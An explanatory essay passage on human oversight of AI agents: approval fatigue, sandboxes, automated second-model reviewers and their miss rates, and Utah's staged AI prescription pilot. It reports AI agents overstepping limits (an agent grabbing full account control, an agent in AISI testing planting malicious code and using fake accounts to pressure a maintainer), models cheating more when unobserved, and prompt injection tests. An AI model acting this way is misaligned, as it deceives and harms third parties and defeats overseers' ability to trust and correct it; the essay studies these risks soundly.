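Disclosure is a limited safeguard. Telling people that a program refused their loan doesn't help them unless they can challenge the refusal. And a warning helps only if people know how to respond to it, as Bridget Driscoll's death suggests.

### Reasons to want a person other than accuracy

Palmer treats the reviewer mainly as a way to catch errors. The law professors Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price dispute this in *Humans in the Loop* (2023), which lists correcting mistakes as one of nine roles that a person in a loop might have. The person may also give reasons for a decision, protect the dignity of those it affects, take responsibility, or slow the process down. Some roles, such as preserving somebody's job, have little to do with the decision itself.

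If the purpose is dignity, a reviewer can be worth having even if they don't make decisions more accurate. A worker about to lose their job may want to explain themselves to someone who can understand and reconsider, which a faster program cannot offer. But the reviewer must have time to listen and the power to change the decision, because a manager who just reads out the program's output may make the worker feel worse.

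Accountability is another reason to require a person to oversee AI, but that person can be blamed for a company's failings, as the attendant was after the Tempe crash. California's Act avoids this by penalising the employer instead of the manager who corroborated the decision. If a law put the blame on the reviewer, companies could easily use reviewers to protect themselves.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price criticise lawmakers for adding a person to a system without deciding what the person is for. They argue that the law should regulate the person and the machine together, but they do not conclude that every system needs a person. A reviewer meant to catch errors needs good data and practice, while one meant to hear appeals needs the authority to reverse decisions.

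Slowing the agent down is the role of human approval that bears most directly on the red flag charge, because it treats delay as a benefit. If an agent makes a harmful mistake in one case out of a thousand and handles a million cases before anyone notices, it harms a thousand people. If approval limits the agent to ten thousand cases over the same period, it harms about ten, even if the reviewers catch nothing. Delay also reduces the agent's benefits, so it is worthwhile only if the possible harm is serious or hard to reverse and nobody yet knows how likely it is.

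Lindsey draws the opposite lesson from a lack of evidence, warning that early rules written in ignorance tend to be bad. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice between them depends on which mistake would be easier to correct. Lawmakers can eventually repeal a rule that proves unnecessary, as Britain did for light vehicles after 15 years, but they cannot reverse a catastrophe. Some of the people a slowdown would restrict have come to favour one. Kuang reports that several industry leaders endorsed a call in September 2026 by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to slow AI development.

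A slow rule also needs a way to end, because it can keep lawmakers from getting the experience they need to relax it, as happened with light vehicles in Britain. An approval rule can avoid this problem if somebody records how often reviewers change the machine's decisions and uses that record to decide when to relax the rule.

### Utah's acne prescriptions

Utah is trying something similar in medicine. On 5 October 2026, it began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026) describes three stages of the pilot.

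| Patients | What the doctor does |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves each prescription before the patient gets it |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews each prescription afterwards |
| After that | Checks a weekly sample |

The pilot is a staged withdrawal that starts with an approval rule, moves to review afterwards and ends with spot checks. The state has also limited how much harm a mistake could do by letting the system choose only from a short list of treatments that patients put on their skin.

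These samples are too small to rule out rare errors. If doctors found no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 percent (3 ÷ 100, by the same reasoning as for deaths per mile). After 500 without an error, it could still be as high as about 0.6 percent. A mistake that affected one patient in a thousand would have about a 61 percent chance of not appearing in the first 500 (e⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.61). Missing such a mistake may be acceptable for acne cream, but not for a drug that could kill someone.

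The doctor would find common faults fairly quickly from the weekly sample, but rare ones slowly. If the doctor checked 20 prescriptions a week and 1 percent were wrong, the chance of finding at least one error would be about 18 percent in any week and 87 percent over ten weeks. The sample size is invented, but the same arithmetic applies to any agent that people supervise by spot checks.

Reaching a set number of patients is also not enough to justify moving to the next stage. If doctors had to correct 20 of the first 100 prescriptions, it would be reckless to start reviewing prescriptions only after they are issued, even if the pilot had reached the required number. The stages protect patients only if the state is willing to keep the system at its current stage when doctors find too many errors.

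### The objection that mandates make unsafe systems acceptable

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms, also criticizes human oversight rules, but for the opposite reason to Palmer. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green reviewed 41 policies and concluded that people mostly cannot provide the oversight they require. Green argued that the rules then do harm by giving agencies a reason to adopt algorithms they should not use at all.

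Suppose a city wants to use a program that predicts which parents will neglect their children, and critics say it makes too many mistakes. The city promises that a social worker will make every final decision. The promise may end the argument, although the program is no more accurate and nobody has tested whether social workers notice its errors. If an error then harms a family, the city can blame the social worker.

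A specialist quoted in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes the same false comfort. The specialist says that too many people see human oversight as "a panacea" and stop worrying about the AI once somebody is looking over it. The British rules create a similar risk, because adding a reviewer can remove a decision from the rules on automated decisions.

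Palmer and Green agree that having a person check every decision may be a poor safeguard. Palmer would remove the person from most decisions and rely on other controls. Green would instead make an agency justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its staff can oversee it, and would let the public review the case before the agency goes ahead. An agency that could not show that oversight worked could not rely on oversight to make the system acceptable.

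Green's approach puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to use the machine, as European aviation regulators have done with the second pilot. This demanding standard could keep out a program that makes fewer mistakes than the officials it would replace. An agency could address this problem by measuring how often each makes mistakes, but few of the laws described here require that.

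## Whether people can supervise AI agents, and what is used instead

People who use AI coding agents approve nearly everything the agents ask to do, and in one experiment 1,053 testers stopped only about one dangerous command in seven. The companies that make these agents have begun replacing human approval with limits on what an agent can reach and with a second AI model that reviews its actions. The second model caught far more than the testers did, but it misses some dangerous actions, and it misses more when it is unclear what the user has permitted. Some models also behave differently when tested, so good test results may not carry over to ordinary use.

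### How many reviewers a hundred agents would need

Most of the evidence comes from programming, where agents are most common. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code, its agent for writing software. According to the summary *Measuring agent autonomy*, the median turn, from when the agent starts working until it stops, lasted 45 seconds. An agent working without a break could complete 80 such turns in an hour.

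A turn may include several actions, such as opening a file or running a command. If only one action per turn needed checking, a company with 100 agents would have 8,000 actions an hour to review. At half a minute each, that would take 67 people working without a break. If the reviewers alternated half an hour of work with half an hour of rest, the schedule that preserved performance in Mackworth's experiment, the company would need about 133.

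Companies reduce the number of approval requests by letting agents do most things without asking. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, normally works in a sandbox, a closed-off part of the computer from which it cannot reach the internet or change other files. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 720 of 10,000 sampled actions by agents inside OpenAI, or 7.2 percent, had to leave the sandbox and so needed approval.

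| What people review | Actions an hour | Time for each | Reviewers needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every action | 8,000 | 30 seconds | 67 |
| Actions that leave the sandbox | 576 | 30 seconds | 5 |
| The riskiest 1 percent | 80 | 30 seconds | 1 |
| The riskiest 1 percent, with time to investigate | 80 | 5 minutes | 7 |

The review times are guesses, and the number of actions could be too low. If each turn contained ten actions, every figure in the last column would be about ten times as high, but the ratio between the rows would stay the same. Many companies could afford seven careful reviewers for a hundred agents.

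The last two rows assume that a program can pick out the riskiest 1 percent of actions for people to review. Anthropic's study *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* found that about 0.8 percent of actions appeared to be irreversible. That would be 64 of the 8,000, so in principle people could review all of them. But if the program missed one in ten, about six irreversible actions an hour would go ahead without review.

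The calculation also assumes that a risky action looks risky by itself. An agent might harmlessly read a confidential file and, an hour later, publish a summary that quotes it. A reviewer who saw only the second action might not recognise the quotation.

### What users do when an agent asks permission

By default, Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93 percent of these requests. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

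A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless, because most requests are harmless. OpenAI's automated reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests (99 percent) in Trębacz and colleagues' sample, and an attentive person might have done the same.

How people set up their agents is better evidence that they find the approval requests tiresome. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Almost half of active command-line users had written standing rules to allow some commands automatically, and many of those rules allowed any Python program, which can do nearly anything. Trębacz and colleagues found a "sizable minority" of users inside OpenAI doing the same. The approval step was still there but nobody had to look at the requests, much as Thomas Peterffy's rubber fingers satisfied Nasdaq's keyboard rule.

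Experienced users give their agents more freedom but interrupt them more often. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that new users let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, rising to more than 40 percent after roughly 750 sessions. Over the same period, the share of the agent's work steps that users interrupted rose from about 5 percent to about 9 percent. Anthropic thinks users move from checking each step in advance (being "in the loop") to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong (being "on the loop").

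Trust may explain only part of the change. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic text reposted by The Greek Courier, points out that manual approval was the default, so some users may have taken a while to set up the product the way they wanted. People who were uncomfortable with agents may also have stopped using them long before their 750th session. On complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupted it, so the agent initiated much of the supervision.

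Surveys of developers using various agents had similar results. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent still often approved at least one type of action without a close look. Code stays in the project, where somebody can read it again later, but a command may delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the code. The developers were therefore often careless about actions they had only one chance to check.

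Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This is probably because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, surveyed 115 software practitioners. About 48 percent said they read permission requests carefully, and about 34 percent said they had become less careful over time. Neither survey used a representative sample, and developers may overestimate their own care. Wu and colleagues cite a trial of early-2025 tools in which experienced programmers misjudged AI's effect on their speed, believing it had made them faster when they took 19 percent longer.

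In August 2026 Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In this mode a second AI model, rather than the user, reviews the agent's actions. Claude works nine times longer between interruptions as a result, according to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*. OpenAI had introduced a similar option for Codex in April, and Trębacz and colleagues report that Codex stops for a person about 200 times less often with it. No law had required users to approve an agent's actions, so both companies could replace that step by changing a setting.

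### Experiments on people checking an agent

Before changing the default, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked with the agent on code written for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

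The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6 percent. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer blocked | 137 | 800 |
| Automated reviewer allowed | 6 | 110 |

Using the testers and the automated reviewer together would have been hardly better than using the automated reviewer alone. The reviewer let through 116 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of them, about 5 percent. That is well below the testers' overall rate, which suggests that people and the automated reviewer tended to have trouble recognising the same commands.

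The testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after answering 50 or more requests. This is how automation bias can develop. Every earlier request had been harmless, so it was reasonable to expect the next one to be harmless too, and reading it closely must have felt like a waste of time.

The share of dangerous commands that the testers refused fell by about 70 percent (1 − 5/17), a much steeper decline than Mackworth found. His subjects only had to watch, while the testers had a coding task to finish, and every request delayed them.

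Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result. A developer whose own database was at risk would also probably read more carefully than the testers, who had nothing to lose if they approved a bad command. The published results don't include how many safe commands the testers refused. Still, human review would have to be several times better in real use to match the automated reviewer.

In an experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues summarise, 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. They either approved each action, left the decisions to an automated reviewer, or wrote a policy in advance about which consequences to allow. The written policies blocked less overreach than either of the other methods. A person looking at a particular request can notice something that nobody thought of when writing the policy. Still, people had explicitly approved most of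 the overreaching actions, so their review helped but was not reliable.

AI can also distort people's judgement of their own work. Wu and colleagues cite an older experiment in which programmers who had an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe that their code was secure. A reviewer who wrongly believes that code is secure sees no reason to check it again, even if they are attentive and have time.

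People seem to be more useful when they review an agent's plan. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39 percent of the plans Claude Code showed them, compared with 3 percent of its requests to take particular actions. A plan comes before the work starts, describes it in ordinary language, and depends on what the user wants, which the user knows better than any model. Some rejections must have been changes of mind and not corrections of mistakes, so the figure doesn't measure how many errors people caught. But it does show that the same users who approve almost every action often reject plans.

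The timing of checks also matters, because an early check can stop an agent from building an hour's work on a misunderstanding. Salerno and colleagues describe a study by Zhou and others in which 48 participants preferred to confirm an agent's work at points during a task instead of only at the end. That preference doesn't prove that people use such checks well.

### Limits on what an agent can reach

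A sandbox protects the rest of the computer without anyone's attention, much as a gate that cuts the power protects a worker's fingers. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* explains that the sandbox limits where the agent can write and whether it can use the network, while a separate policy sets when it must ask for approval. In OpenAI's sample, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the sandbox.

Sandboxes are inconvenient to use. Anthropic describes them as safe but hard to maintain, because somebody has to configure each new thing the agent needs, and giving it network access breaks the isolation. Trębacz and colleagues found that frustrated users switched to a mode with no restrictions. A slightly looser sandbox may therefore protect people better than a strict one if they are less likely to turn it off.

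An isolated test environment goes further and gives the agent a copy of the system to work on, so that mistakes do little harm. This is useful for trying out an agent, but its work eventually has to reach the real system to be of any use. The copy also has to be properly closed off, which was a problem in several tests in 2026.

Making actions reversible limits the harm from mistakes that nobody prevented. Claude Code's automated reviewer doesn't check ordinary edits to files in the user's project, because programmers keep earlier versions and can restore them. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them give agents more autonomy, the developers asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible in more than half of their responses.

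Restoring a file doesn't always undo the harm caused by an edit. If the file controls a live service, for example, the service may read the new version and delete customers' records before anyone restores the old one. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of Claude Code's auto mode, found that unchecked file edits were a major reason dangerous actions got through.

### A second model as reviewer

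In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reviews the agent's commands. It receives the commands and the user's instructions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. If it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can look for a safer way to continue. OpenAI's Codex has a similar system and finds an acceptable alternative after more than half of refusals.

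Anthropic's August article describes a case in which someone at the company asked for read-only access to billing data and the agent tried to use a role with full control of the account. The reviewer noticed that the action went beyond the request. A tired person could easily have approved the action, because the task itself was legitimate.

How many dangerous actions get through depends heavily on the test. The highest figure in the table comes from the independent test, as reported in Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*

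| Test | Company whose reviewer it was | Dangerous actions missed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what staff wanted | Anthropic | 17% | Anthropic |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside | Anthropic | 5.7% | Anthropic |
| 1,053 commands from the experiment with testers | Anthropic | 11% | Anthropic |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements | Anthropic | 7% | Anthropic |
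| 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks | Anthropic | 81% | Machine Heart |
| Artificial cases of an agent exceeding its instructions | OpenAI | 9.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |
| Artificial attacks using hidden instructions | OpenAI | 0.7% | Trębacz and colleagues |

The 81 percent comes from tasks the researchers chose in which the user's aim was clear but not how far the agent could go in pursuing it, so it is not an estimate for everyday work. However, a reviewer is most needed in such cases, and Anthropic found its own reviewer weakest in them. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For instance, it might treat permission for one action as permission for a similar one later. Only the user could have settled whether they had agreed, so the agent should stop and ask in these cases.

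The 17 percent comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent. It also reflects Anthropic's choice to accept more misses in exchange for fewer false alarms. The reviewer starts with a quick check, which by itself missed only 6.6 percent of those actions but blocked 8.5 percent of harmless ones. A slower second check reconsiders whatever the quick one flags, which reduced false alarms to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

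That means 40 false alarms instead of 850 for every 10,000 harmless actions. British engineers made a comparable choice when they gave automatic level crossings a short warning to reduce delays. In both cases the system became less protective so that people would tolerate it.

These reviewers also have to deal with prompt injection, in which somebody hides instructions for the agent in a web page or document it reads. In a test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three Anthropic models running in auto mode, while 5.8 percent succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running with OpenAI's automated reviewer. But only 0.09 percent of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without a reviewer, so most of the protection came from the models themselves. OpenAI also released a new version of its reviewer shortly before Anthropic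 published the results.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Of the sessions in which people approved the actions, 6.3 percent contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves, and if users followed that advice, the manual sessions would have included more dangerous work.

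Neither company presents its reviewer as a guarantee. Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled OpenAI's reviewer and that it isn't designed to protect against a model that is deliberately hiding its intentions.

### Logs, samples and emergency stops

A log lets people find out afterwards what an agent did. In *AI systems could cover up misbehavior*, Rein (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, writes that agents in recent incidents left plenty of evidence in their logs and written reasoning, which made it much easier to notice what had happened. Rein argues that companies should still protect their logging systems as carefully as anything else that matters to security, because a log is of little use if the agent can alter it.

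Reading every log would take as many people as approving every action, so companies could check a random sample instead. Like the spot checks in Utah's pilot, this would find rare problems slowly. If seven actions in 10,000 should be refused, as in OpenAI's sample, a hundred agents taking 8,000 actions an hour would attempt between five and six of these an hour. A person checking a random 1 percent of all actions would find one about every 18 hours (1 ÷ (8,000 × 0.0007 × 0.01)). Sampling is more useful for measuring how often the automated reviewer is wrong, which matters because the reviewer makes nearly all the decisions.

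Both companies have automatic emergency stops. Claude Code hands control back to the user if the reviewer blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. Codex stops after three refusals in a row or ten in the last 50 reviews, according to OpenAI's documentation. Like trading halts, these stops work without anyone deciding that something is wrong. But they respond only to refused actions, so they do nothing about actions the reviewer mistakenly allows.

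People can be slow to stop an automated system even when they learn of a problem early. An OpenAI report linked in Rein's article describes an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot. A monitoring system flagged the agent within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run didn't end for another two and a half hours. At 80 actions an hour, an agent could take about 200 more actions in that time. Knight Capital's staff also noticed their problem early, but needed 45 minutes to stop their trading system.

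### Models that behave differently in tests

An automatic barrier works the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, so regulators could learn a good deal about a barrier, or about the systems in a new airliner, by testing them. Only the people involved might behave differently during a test. Current AI models, however, often detect that they are being tested, and this sometimes changes what they do.

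A model can look better than it is if it changes its behaviour when tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the instructions began with a sentence saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. The same sentence made little difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of attempts without it and 53 percent with it. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls the results very tentative.

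Agents can also behave worse in tests than in real use. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found that all six models they studied responded worse to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent only that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring changed the results substantially, for the better if the description was correct and for the worse if it was wrong. The models with the largest gaps were those that most often guessed wrongly what a test was measuring.

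So a model's test results may be too good or too bad, and the developer can't assume that the error is in the safe direction. Nor can the developer always find out how large the error is. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2. In 43 percent of the audit's transcripts, Anthropic found signs that the model had treated the situation as a test and let that influence a choice, compared with between 32 and 36 percent for three earlier models. But Anthropic gave little or no estimate, cheema complains, of how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction.

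This makes staged withdrawal harder to apply to AI agents, because a safety record built in tests may not show how they behave in real use. Records from real use are better evidence, as they were for Waymo's cars. OpenAI has started to track the gap between agents' behavior in tests and in real use, which requires being able to see what they do in ordinary work.

Monitoring AI agents may be getting more difficult. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests new models before their release, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* and a technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026). Both publications report that many of the properties that let a monitor catch a model doing something undesirable were weakening, some of them faster than AISI had expected. Automated reviewers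 and logs both depend on such properties, so the miss rates that Anthropic and OpenAI measured in 2026 could rise with later models even if the reviewers don't get worse.

### The agent that put pressure on a maintainer

AISI also had an incident in July 2026, while testing how well AI agents could carry out cyberattacks. The agents had internet access because a real attacker would have it. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against people who had nothing to do with the test.

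AISI (2026) reports that in the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project, which is software that anyone may propose changes to. Other people who installed the software would then have received the malicious code. The agent also created fake accounts and used them to press the person who maintains the project to accept the change. Nobody had told it to do this. AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

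The human approval step belonged to the project that the agent was attacking. *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes AISI's account of how the agent used the fake identities to try to get the code approved. A maintainer's approval is a stronger safeguard than clicking through permission requests, since maintainers usually know their code well. But the agent tried to deceive the maintainer, whereas none of the older machines could put pressure on the person who was supposed to check them.

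AISI itself probably had nobody approving the agent's actions as it worked, since it introduced real-time monitoring only after the incident. Requiring the agent to get permission before creating an account or submitting code on an outside website might well have helped. A reviewer would have had relatively few requests to read, and a fake account meant to influence a stranger should have stood out.

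But the agent's assignment was to attack things, so the reviewer would have had to notice that this target was real. If the requests had arrived among hundreds of simulated attacks, the reviewer might have approved them out of habit, as the testers in Anthropic's experiment did. Blocking the agent's access to outside websites would have prevented the attack without relying on anyone to notice.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. Its paper *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that AISI tightened the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed the tests. It resumed most of its testing around the start of October.
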